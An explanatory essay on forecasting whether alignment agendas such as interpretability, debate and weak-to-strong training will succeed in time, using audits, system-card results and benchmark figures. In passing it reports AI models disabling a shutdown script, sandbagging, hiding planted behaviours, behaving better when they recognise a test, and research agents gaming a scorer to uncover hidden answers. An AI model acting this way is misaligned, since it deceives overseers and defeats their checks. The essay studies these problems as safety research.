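# Judging from early slow progress whether an alignment research agenda will finish in time

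## The agenda, the finish line and the deadline

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. Much of this work is organized into research agendas, each with a stated goal and a method for reaching it, which one or more teams pursue over years. The results matter most for AI systems that nobody has built yet, so the people who fund and staff an agenda want to know whether it will finish before those systems arrive. They usually have to judge this from a few small gains.

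In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Whether an agenda is on track depends on its speed as well as its results, and the speed of a young agenda is hard to judge.

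### Three kinds of agenda

Interpretability researchers explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. A neural network consists of billions of numbers set by training. Its developers can read every number but do not know what most of them mean. In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, researchers look for features (internal patterns that stand for concepts) and circuits (groups of components that together produce a behaviour). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambitious researchers, who want a complete account of how a model computes, from pragmatic ones, who want whatever partial understanding helps to make future systems safe. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of an early gain. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen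 attention heads, each made up of 64 channels. Gao's team at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it trains specially to be readable. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of.

Scalable oversight covers methods by which people or weaker AI systems can judge the work of stronger ones. In debate, the best-known proposal, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In amplification, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers then train a stronger AI on the combined result. Early gains are usually rises in a judge's accuracy. Several small experiments have compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one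 answer and takes the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges did better under debate than under consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

Verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a system meets a stated specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also counts designs that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability. According to *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025), a full guarantee needs a formal statement of what counts as safe, a model of how the system's actions affect the world, and a verifier that checks the system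 against both. Early gains tend to be proofs about something small. One route is to turn an algorithm that a network has learned into ordinary code and verify the code. The *Singapore Consensus* illustrates the limits of this with a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but could not write down the image processing people use to recognise their mothers. For AI agents, which plan and act over many steps, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found only one approach with demonstrated use in production, runtime monitoring, in which software checks actions as the agent takes them. Its guarantees reach one step or a few steps ahead.

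### What the judgement needs

Judging whether an agenda will finish in time takes four inputs. The finish line is the result the agenda must deliver to be useful for safety, stated clearly enough to tell whether researchers have reached it. The progress measure is a number for how close researchers are to the finish line. The rate of progress is how fast that number changes. The deadline is the date by which the result is needed, usually the arrival of AI systems that would be dangerous without it.

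*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contains rough versions of all four. The finish line is a "brain scan" for AI models, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. To measure progress, the essay gives counts. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features in a mid-sized commercial model, while even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Amodei would "bet strongly" on reaching the finish line within five to ten years, but he expected extremely powerful AI as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set itself a nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

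Thirty million features is 3% of a billion, but that doesn't mean the brain scan is 3% finished, because Amodei concedes that even a complete list of concepts and circuits would leave a gap between theory and practical use. He bases his estimate of five to ten years on his reading of several recent breakthroughs, not on the feature counts.

A finish line can also be too vague. Gao admits that "full understanding" of a network has no watertight definition. One commenter on Gao's post argued that if the goal is for a person to be able to answer any question about a system, it is unattainable, because no person can hold that much detail. If the goal is only to get more robust answers than today's, the commenter could not see what still made it ambitious. Gao replies that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, is also hard to define, yet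 capabilities research has advanced very fast. This is a fair defence of doing the research, but it is less helpful to a forecaster, who cannot estimate when the research will reach a goal that isn't clearly defined.

### Two finish lines

The deadline depends on other people's research. In a simple model that Gao described in a forum post, capabilities research and alignment research each have a finish line. For capabilities it is an AGI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe, and for alignment it is the ability to align that same system. The outcome is bad if capabilities research finishes first, but if alignment research does, the danger has passed only for the moment, because capabilities keep improving and alignment has to improve in proportion. Gao thought there was a worryingly large chance that alignment research would not even finish first.

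Gao adds a worry about automation. At some point before the dangerous threshold, AI systems may do most AI research. If they speed up both fields equally, whichever field is behind at that moment stays behind. Alignment research would then need a special advantage to catch up, and Gao considers a few candidates:

- AI might help alignment more, because capabilities work consists largely of adding hardware. Gao replies that the reliance on hardware may only reflect weak theory and expensive engineering, both of which AI could fix. Capabilities researchers are also far more numerous, so an equal boost to every researcher widens the gap.
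- Companies might give most of their automated research time to alignment. Gao would expect such companies to be spending more on alignment already, and companies holding most of the automated research capacity would have to make the same choice.
- Alignment might prove easy. Gao thinks it is a problem people tend to underestimate, and that the few comparable problems, such as computer security, are not encouraging.

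Gao does not claim much confidence in the model, and its most doubtful step is the equal speed-up. The question has become practical, though. In September 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern".

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the problem similarly, but without a single threshold. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Alignment research widens the range, but developers and governments can also hold the frontier back, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint. In Gao's terms, restraint moves the deadline. An agenda that is two years late on present trends might be on time after a pause, so anyone who judges an agenda too slow is also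 assuming something about how others will behave.

Both models concern alignment as a whole, but a single agenda can reach its own finish line without solving alignment. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd complains that existing plans for interpretability and for AI control (safeguards meant to work even if a model is untrustworthy) "only aid and backstop alignment". A single agenda also has to keep pace with AI systems as they improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games, including debate, in which every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. An oversight method can therefore improve every year and still fall further behind the systems it is meant to oversee.

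### What "in time" means

Some finish lines are all-or-nothing. A proof with a missing step is not yet a proof, and safe behaviour can't be guaranteed until the specification, the world model and the verifier all exist. With other finish lines, partial success already lowers the risk, as when a monitor catches some but not all deceptive behaviour.

Suppose the deadline is five years away. One team is working on a proof that will take six years. A second team has a detector that catches 10% of dangerous behaviour after one year and improves by ten percentage points a year. Neither will be finished by the deadline, but the detector will catch half of the dangerous behaviour by then, while the unfinished proof will contribute nothing. A forecast for the proof should therefore estimate the probability of finishing before the deadline, while a forecast for the detector should estimate what level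 it will have reached and how much risk that level removes. Extending the deadline by a year would give the first team time to complete the proof, but would only raise the detector from 50% to 60%.

Interpretability researchers disagree about how useful partial success would be. Amodei calls the race between interpretability and AI capabilities "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he described a shift from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", and argued that even moderately reliable detection of deceptive AI would be very valuable. Barez and colleagues report that proponents of the ambitious approach answer that partial understanding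 cannot rule out hidden failures. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which researchers examine 30% of a model's computation, find no circuit for deception, and announce that the model has none, although there is one in the other 70%.

This case shows that catching half of all dangerous behaviour halves the risk only if the missed half is no worse than the rest, a condition the detector example left out. If a model learns to hide from the detector, the missed half will be worse. Partial success can also do harm if it leads a developer to deploy a system that the developer would otherwise have held back. Nanda's answer is to combine several imperfect safeguards, which works to the extent that they fail in different circumstances.

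Behind this dispute is a wider one about whether marginal improvements are enough. In the discussion under *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the post in which Nanda's team explained its change of direction, one commenter complained that much of the safety field no longer even aspires to solve misalignment. Another replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from marginal improvements. Carlsmith leans towards the second view, warning that too much attention to "provably safe" systems can draw effort away from duller methods that would work. But he also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, in which case marginal improvements may not be enough. An agenda's finish line thus depends partly on how hard one thinks alignment is, so two funders can read the same results and reasonably disagree about whether the work is late.

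### Three curves with the same beginning

Even when the other inputs are settled, the rate of progress still has to be estimated, and a few early results are weak evidence about it. Under exponential growth, a measure rises by a constant percentage each period, so it doubles at regular intervals and its largest absolute gains come last. Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which starts almost exponentially, then slows and levels off. In a stall, further work brings no detectable gain on the measure that matters.

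Each pattern is plausible for an alignment agenda. Gao expects researchers to learn from a fully understood small model how to build a larger understandable one, and growth that feeds on itself in this way can be exponential. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues for a ceiling, because there may be no explanation of a terabyte-sized model short enough for a person to grasp. In verification, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no finite formal verifier can certify every case of compliant behaviour if the cases can be arbitrarily complex, though that ceiling could lie well above what safety requires. Interpretability has also stalled before. According to Amodei, researchers found that most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts, which blocked progress until they borrowed the sparse autoencoder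 from signal processing to separate the concepts.

Suppose an agenda's methods score 2%, 3% and 4% of the way to the finish line in three successive years, with an error of about one point either way. These scores fit exponential growth of about 40% a year, which would reach the finish line a little over nine years after the last result. They also fit an S-curve that levels off at 10%, or a stall at 3% where the apparent rise is measurement error. Researchers can tell these curves apart only later, when the score has moved by more than its error, and by then much of the time before the deadline may be gone.

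Waiting for better evidence is therefore risky, and so is acting without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and delaying can leave society exposed. A funder also has a fixed budget, which is why Barez and colleagues advise anyone planning a large investment in mechanistic interpretability to estimate first how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same resources. After seeing two or three small gains, the funder has to ask whether more money now would get the agenda to the finish line, or a useful part of the way there, before the deadline, and whether the same money would reduce the risk more elsewhere.

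## Choosing a measure of progress: the case of interpretability

The scores of 2%, 3% and 4% in the last example assumed that somebody could measure progress toward the final goal directly. Alignment researchers almost never can, because their goals concern AI systems that do not exist yet. Instead, they track something they can measure on today's models and hope that it moves with the real goal. If it does not, even careful curve-fitting won't help predict when they will reach that goal.

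Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, having mostly worked without them for a year. A proxy task is a test that researchers can run on today's models, where success should be evidence of progress towards the real goal. To check a candidate task, the team asks whether success on it would change researchers' minds about how close the goal is. Even a good proxy task can become unreliable once people optimise hard for it (Goodhart's law). The team's example is a lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as a model writing that it ought to lie now. It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

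### Sparse autoencoders

As text passes through a language model, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simple network that researchers train to pull apart the concepts jumbled together in them. In its standard form it works like this:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. Call one such list *x*.
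2. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list *f*, with one entry for each feature. It multiplies *x* by a table of weights, adds a constant to each entry and sets every negative result to zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. Each feature has its own direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its entry in *f*. Call the result *y*.
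4. Training adjusts the weights to make ‖*x* − *y*‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of *f*) as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most entries of *f* to zero, and λ sets how heavy it is.
5. People, or another AI system, read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and write down what the passages have in common.

The results can be surprisingly specific. Amodei mentions one feature for genres of music that express discontent and another for the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the bridge feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

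An autoencoder allowed to use every feature at once can rebuild its input well without explaining anything. Researchers therefore compare designs at the same sparsity, meaning the same typical number of active features. They also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text.

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and in some ways the work went well. Researchers found designs with lower error at the same sparsity, and the method still worked when they scaled it up to frontier models. But the team wanted to know whether the method could give a readable account of any activation, and it felt it had learned little about this in the first six months after Anthropic's early results. An error of zero would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how useful a lower, non-zero error would be. A forecaster could have fitted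 a curve to the error figures and predicted when the error would reach any given level, but would not have known which level the team needed to reach.

The team learned much more from proxy tasks. One involved probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. The team predicted that a probe built from a few autoencoder features would perform better than an ordinary probe on out-of-distribution data, meaning text unlike the text used to train it. This prediction was mostly wrong. Results were similarly poor on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a given person or thing. The team cut back its work on autoencoders because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment.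 It doubts that it could have concluded this with any confidence from the error figures.

This is one team's account in hindsight, and its conclusion depends on the tasks the team chose. Probing and unlearning start from a concept the researcher already has in mind, and the team now thinks sparse autoencoders add least in such cases. Sparse autoencoders would have done better on tasks built around discovery. Even so, a funder can learn something about what the method can do from a poor result on a task like probing or unlearning, and low reconstruction error did not show this.

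### Counting features and shrinking circuits

Anthropic's count of features in Claude 3 Sonnet looks more like a progress bar, because it can be compared with Amodei's guess of a billion concepts in total. Going from 30 million to a billion takes about five doublings. If the count doubled every year, the list would be complete in about five years, or a little over eight if the true total were ten billion.

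I would not put much weight on either date.

The measure has an upper bound, but that bound is a guess and grows with the model, so a complete list of features for this year's model would be incomplete for next year's. The count also depends partly on the computing budget, because researchers choose the length of *f* before training and more computing power lets them add features whether or not the extra ones matter. Even at 100%, researchers would have a full inventory of a model's concepts but no account of how they combine to produce an action.

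Circuit size comes closer to measuring explanation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models in which most connection weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks in Python code, each with two possible answers. One task is to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or double quote mark. For each task, an algorithm deletes as much of the model as it can while meeting a fixed standard of accuracy, and freezes each deleted part at its average activation. The circuit is whatever remains, and its size is the number of connections in it. At equal overall ability, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones.

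The quotation-mark circuit has just nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, a second distinguishes single from double, and an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Circuit size has a minimum, set by what the task requires, but no value that would mean the whole model is understood. Researchers could find the smallest possible circuit for all 20 tasks and still know very little about the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they spent about a day on each of three circuits to check that a person could follow them. One of these checks is better evidence of understanding than any count of connections. They had worked out that a model computed how deeply a Python list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute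 the signal and make the model close the list with the wrong bracket. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group deliberately trains a fault into a model, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Amodei describes an early exercise in which several teams found the fault, some with help from interpretability tools. A success rate of 100% means that the auditors found every planted fault in the set.

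Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses two extra copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards the pair for a close match. This is reconstruction error again, but Anthropic also ran an audit to test whether the descriptions were useful. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Without access to the data that had implanted the motivation, an auditor identified it 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool, and less than 3% of the time without it, even when other interpretability tools were available. Anthropic calls the audit a toy model and warns that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details.

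Interpretability tools did less well in a much larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* built 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited them. It could always chat with the target model, and in each set of trials it had one extra tool. At the end of a trial it made ten guesses, and the trial counted as a success if any of them was right.

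| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the target | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | The helper writes varied openings, which the target continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | The target writes what the user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | The target continues a reply whose first words are already fixed | 51.6% |
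| Petri | Supplies records of earlier automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering is the only one of these tools that works on the model's internals, and it made the agent perform worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target. Averaged across five internal tools, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned it from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence when tested alone and still not help the agent, which might use it too rarely, fail to separate useful evidence from noise, or draw the wrong conclusion.

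An agent using chat alone, with no special tool, can find 35.5% of the planted behaviours, and a more capable agent would probably find more. Audit success rates could therefore rise for years without any progress in interpretability. A better measure is how much a tool improves on the results of an equally capable auditor without it, which is what *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures. It also helps to keep the test the same. The 12–15% from Anthropic's game and the 58% from AuditBench can't be used to show a trend because they come from different targets and auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so others could repeat the same audit every year.

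Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than faults that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* notes that results can vary considerably with how researchers implant a behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool's gains carry over to natural behaviours. It is also hard to keep an audit blind. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that deliberately underperform on tests, used ten models and one team of auditors. Several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising only in later work by people who knew which models were underperforming. The researchers say this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked in a blind audit.

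### A misalignment rate of zero

Developers also test finished models for faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes one such test, in which 100 artificial scenarios gave a model the chance to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, took a misaligned action in about 11% of the scenarios, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in none. However, Sonnet 4.5 showed what researchers call evaluation awareness in over 80% of the scenarios, writing that it might be in a test.

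Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether this awareness explained the perfect score. They looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent the awareness. Some were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They computed others from pairs of sentences, one describing a test and one an ordinary conversation, by subtracting the activations for one from those for the other. They then suppressed one direction at a time and reran the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing less often in every case. With some directions suppressed, it also began to misbehave, usually in 1% to 5% of scenarios and in 8% to 9% at most. Suppressing ten random features equally strongly produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model was probably not enough by itself to cause the misbehavior.

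Nanda's team concluded that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. Anthropic's results support a milder conclusion. Sonnet 4.5 does seem to have improved on Sonnet 4, though by less than its scores implied. In a second test, with 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppressing evaluation awareness raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehavior from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in over 40%. In a third test, about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 8% to 9% rate could be too high, because it is the highest of many results and suppression may have impaired the model's reasoning, or too low, because some awareness may have survived the suppression.

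This could seriously mislead a forecaster. On the first test, the raw scores fall from 11% to 0%, which makes the problem look solved. With the highest corrected figure, they fall only to 8% or 9%, a difference of two or three scenarios in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

A constant error would do less harm, since it would largely cancel out when one compared this year's model with last year's. Evaluation awareness has not stayed constant:

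- Apollo Research, an outside tester of Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that awareness partly explained its low rates of deception, according to Fortune (2025).
- Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of misalignment tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them, as a passage quoted by Willison explains.
- With its natural language autoencoders, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, against less than 1% of real conversations.
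- For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported much more spoken awareness than in earlier models, and internal activity that largely distinguished tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

If awareness makes models behave better under test, its growth will look like progress in alignment.

Recognising a test is also a capability, so safety scores may partly track how capable a model is. Sonnet 5 beat its predecessor on most of Anthropic's alignment measures but fell short of the company's more capable models. The pattern isn't strict, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, then the most capable model the company had trained, rates it as slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. Still, a rising safety score is weak evidence for a particular agenda unless someone has compared models of similar capability with and without the agenda's methods.

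Anthropic has considered the risk that its own measures might mislead it. In a heading in its February 2026 risk report, it claims there is "little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk" in its alignment assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is less sure in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition. He argues that Goodhart's law can work subtly because developers who know what they will measure are likely to manage it, even if they never train on the test.

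### Amodei's forecast in late 2026

In April 2025, Amodei forecast an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. That window ends between 2030 and 2035, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Anthropic's separate target of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027 is nearly due.

Anthropic uses interpretability more than it used to. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" several methods as practical tools. By June 2026, its researchers were using them to show that when Mythos 5 took reckless actions for a user, it internally registered them as transgressive. In October, an update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* stated that all recent system cards included evidence from interpretability.

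Adoption does not show that the methods are reliable, however, and the evidence on reliability is less encouraging. In May 2026 Anthropic had a goal, due on October 1, of building interpretability findings into its alignment assessments and checking its methods on intentionally misaligned models. In its October update, Anthropic reported that it had done such checks less extensively than intended, and it retired the goal while it reconsiders which alignment goals work best. The remaining goals cover security, misuse, internal monitoring and policy, and none sets a date for interpretability.

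Anthropic's August risk report supports the same conclusion. Its definition of misalignment, which Mowshowitz quotes, refers to what a person could see with powerful interpretability tools that "may not currently exist". According to Axios, Anthropic also used the report to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had missed three cases of its models hacking real websites during an evaluation until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A reliable interpretability tool might have detected this tendency beforehand.

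On this evidence, Anthropic has not met the 2027 target and does not appear close. The target is also hard to score as worded, because nobody can say what share of a model's problems a tool detects without knowing how many problems there are. Planting faults solves this by fixing the total in advance, but the 12–15% from Anthropic's audit is the success rate for a single fault in a single model, so it does not measure overall progress.

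### DeepMind's change of course and Gao's reply

When Nanda's team announced its change of direction in December 2025, complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach to its members, though they did not call it impossible. They thought researchers should choose problems on which they could measure progress, and should set time limits on open-ended exploration.

They also argued for trying the simplest method first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script when it was solving mathematics problems and had been warned that it would soon be shut down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the instructions stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so the team did not need to examine its internals. This sets a demanding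 standard for new interpretability techniques, which have to outperform reading and prompting as well as earlier interpretability techniques.

Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the older goal and thinks the field has good ways to measure progress towards it. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with ones predicted from its written explanation and see whether the model still performs well. They can also delete everything outside a circuit and check that the behaviour survives. His team's circuits pass a slightly stricter version of the second test than the 2022 circuit did. Every technique scores zero on the strictest tests, and Gao proposes working up to them through weaker ones.

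That is reasonable, but it makes the agenda's speed hard to judge. If everything scores zero on a test, researchers can't use it to tell a stall from steady progress below its threshold. If they keep moving to stricter tests, their scores may stay flat while their understanding improves. Gao sees a related problem with incentives, because few people want to publish a result that looks no more impressive than an old one, even if it passed a harder test.

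Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, and they have struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way, and hope instead to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and look for patterns that recur in larger ones. They have also begun linking sparse models to ordinary ones, so that a sparse model might explain a narrow but important behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the work a very ambitious bet with no guarantee of extending to more capable systems. The 16-fold reduction in circuit size is progress on small models, but we can't tell from it how quickly the method is approaching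 large ones.

One commenter on Gao's post argued that the pragmatic approach is also limited. If developers use an interpretability signal to correct a model, they give it an incentive to hide what the signal detects. A deeper understanding might let them fix the cause instead, so the ambitious approach could eventually be worth more even if it is slower now. The commenter thought an agenda could count as promising if it might produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. Ten years is a long time for anyone who shares Amodei's expectations about powerful AI.

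Much of the disagreement stems from different expectations about what dangerous systems will be like. Nanda's team expects that, if they arrive soon, the first ones will roughly resemble today's language models, which would make proxy tasks on today's models a fair guide. Gao expects AGI to look very different and wants knowledge that will still apply to it. If he is right, a method could do well on every current proxy task and still fail on AGI. It is also unclear, however, how much an understanding of small sparse models would carry over.

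## What the oversight and verification records show so far

Oversight and verification researchers can measure some of their results more easily than interpretability researchers can. In most oversight experiments, the researchers already know the right answers, so they can count how often a weak judge or teacher reaches them. In verification, a computer either accepts a proof or rejects it. But neither field has a long series of comparable results on the problem that matters for safety. The closest is a yearly competition to verify neural networks, which began in 2020.

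### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model take turns presenting evidence and attacking each other's claims, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge, who knows less than they do. The judge only has to follow the point on which the debaters disagree, not the whole argument. The proposal works only if defending a lie is harder than exposing it.

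Experimenters usually create the difference in knowledge by hiding a text from the judge. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about long stories that the human judges had not read. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one adviser, a setup called consultancy. In February 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were then right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

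The debaters, the judges and the conditions all changed between the two studies, so the rise from 84% to 88% doesn't show how fast the research progressed in the year between them.

In July 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant was as likely to defend the wrong answer as the right one. It also beat leaving the judge to answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the judge and debaters saw the same material, the results were mixed. This is worrying for safety because a superhuman system would be more capable than its overseers, and giving them the same documents would not make up for the difference.

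The study of four oversight games by Joshua Engels and colleagues, mentioned earlier, comes closest to giving a curve, but it plots success against the capability gap, not time. In one comparison, the overseen system was 400 Elo points ahead of its overseer, a lead at which a chess player would expect to take about 91% of the points. The overseer succeeded in about 52% of debates, but in only 14% of games of Mafia (a party game of hidden roles), 10% of attempts to spot a back door in code and 9% of war games. A fair time series for debate would have to hold this gap constant and reuse the same questions, and no group has published one.

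The available evidence is testimony. In March 2026, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) described debate work at Google DeepMind as slow, even with very strong teams and AI assistance. The researchers had run into problems that were hard to foresee, such as AI jurors whose judgments were too alike and a need for datasets on which to measure improvement. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, sounds more positive in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He said basic oversight methods had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. Both accounts could be right. If the field has been short of effort, its slow record is weaker evidence that the problem is hard, and a funder could learn more by paying for a serious attempt.

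### Weak-to-strong training and the performance gap

In weak-to-strong training, a weak model stands in for human supervisors and a strong one for the superhuman AI they would have to supervise. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers train the weak model on correct answers and record its accuracy, the weak baseline.
2. The weak model labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
3. Researchers train the strong model on those labels and test it.
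4. They train another copy of the strong model on the correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result under weak supervision − weak baseline) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 90% after training on correct labels but 75% after training on the weak model's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. PGR becomes unstable when the gap between the weak model's score and the strong model's score with correct labels is small. If the latter were 65% instead of 90%, an error of one percentage point in the strong model's score after training on weak labels would shift the PGR by 0.2. Calculating PGR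 also requires correct labels, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in December 2023, training GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% once they changed the training objective to let it keep its own confident answers. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered only about 10%. Developers train real assistants on preferences like these, so the low figure was arguably more important.

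By 2026, AI agents were running the experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a student with four billion. The task was again to predict which chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

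The figures 0.1, 0.23 and 0.97 do not form a single trend, because the 2023 figure comes from different models and data. There are also good reasons to discount the 0.97. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting whatever happened to suit the test. Some also exploited the scoring directly, for example by flipping the prediction for a single example and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden answer. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team disqualified the hacks it detected.

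The agents have nearly closed the gap on the proxy task, but testing their methods elsewhere is a better check. The best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. It had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but it improved the production model's result by only half a point, which was within the noise. They tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, and suspect that a better attempt might succeed.

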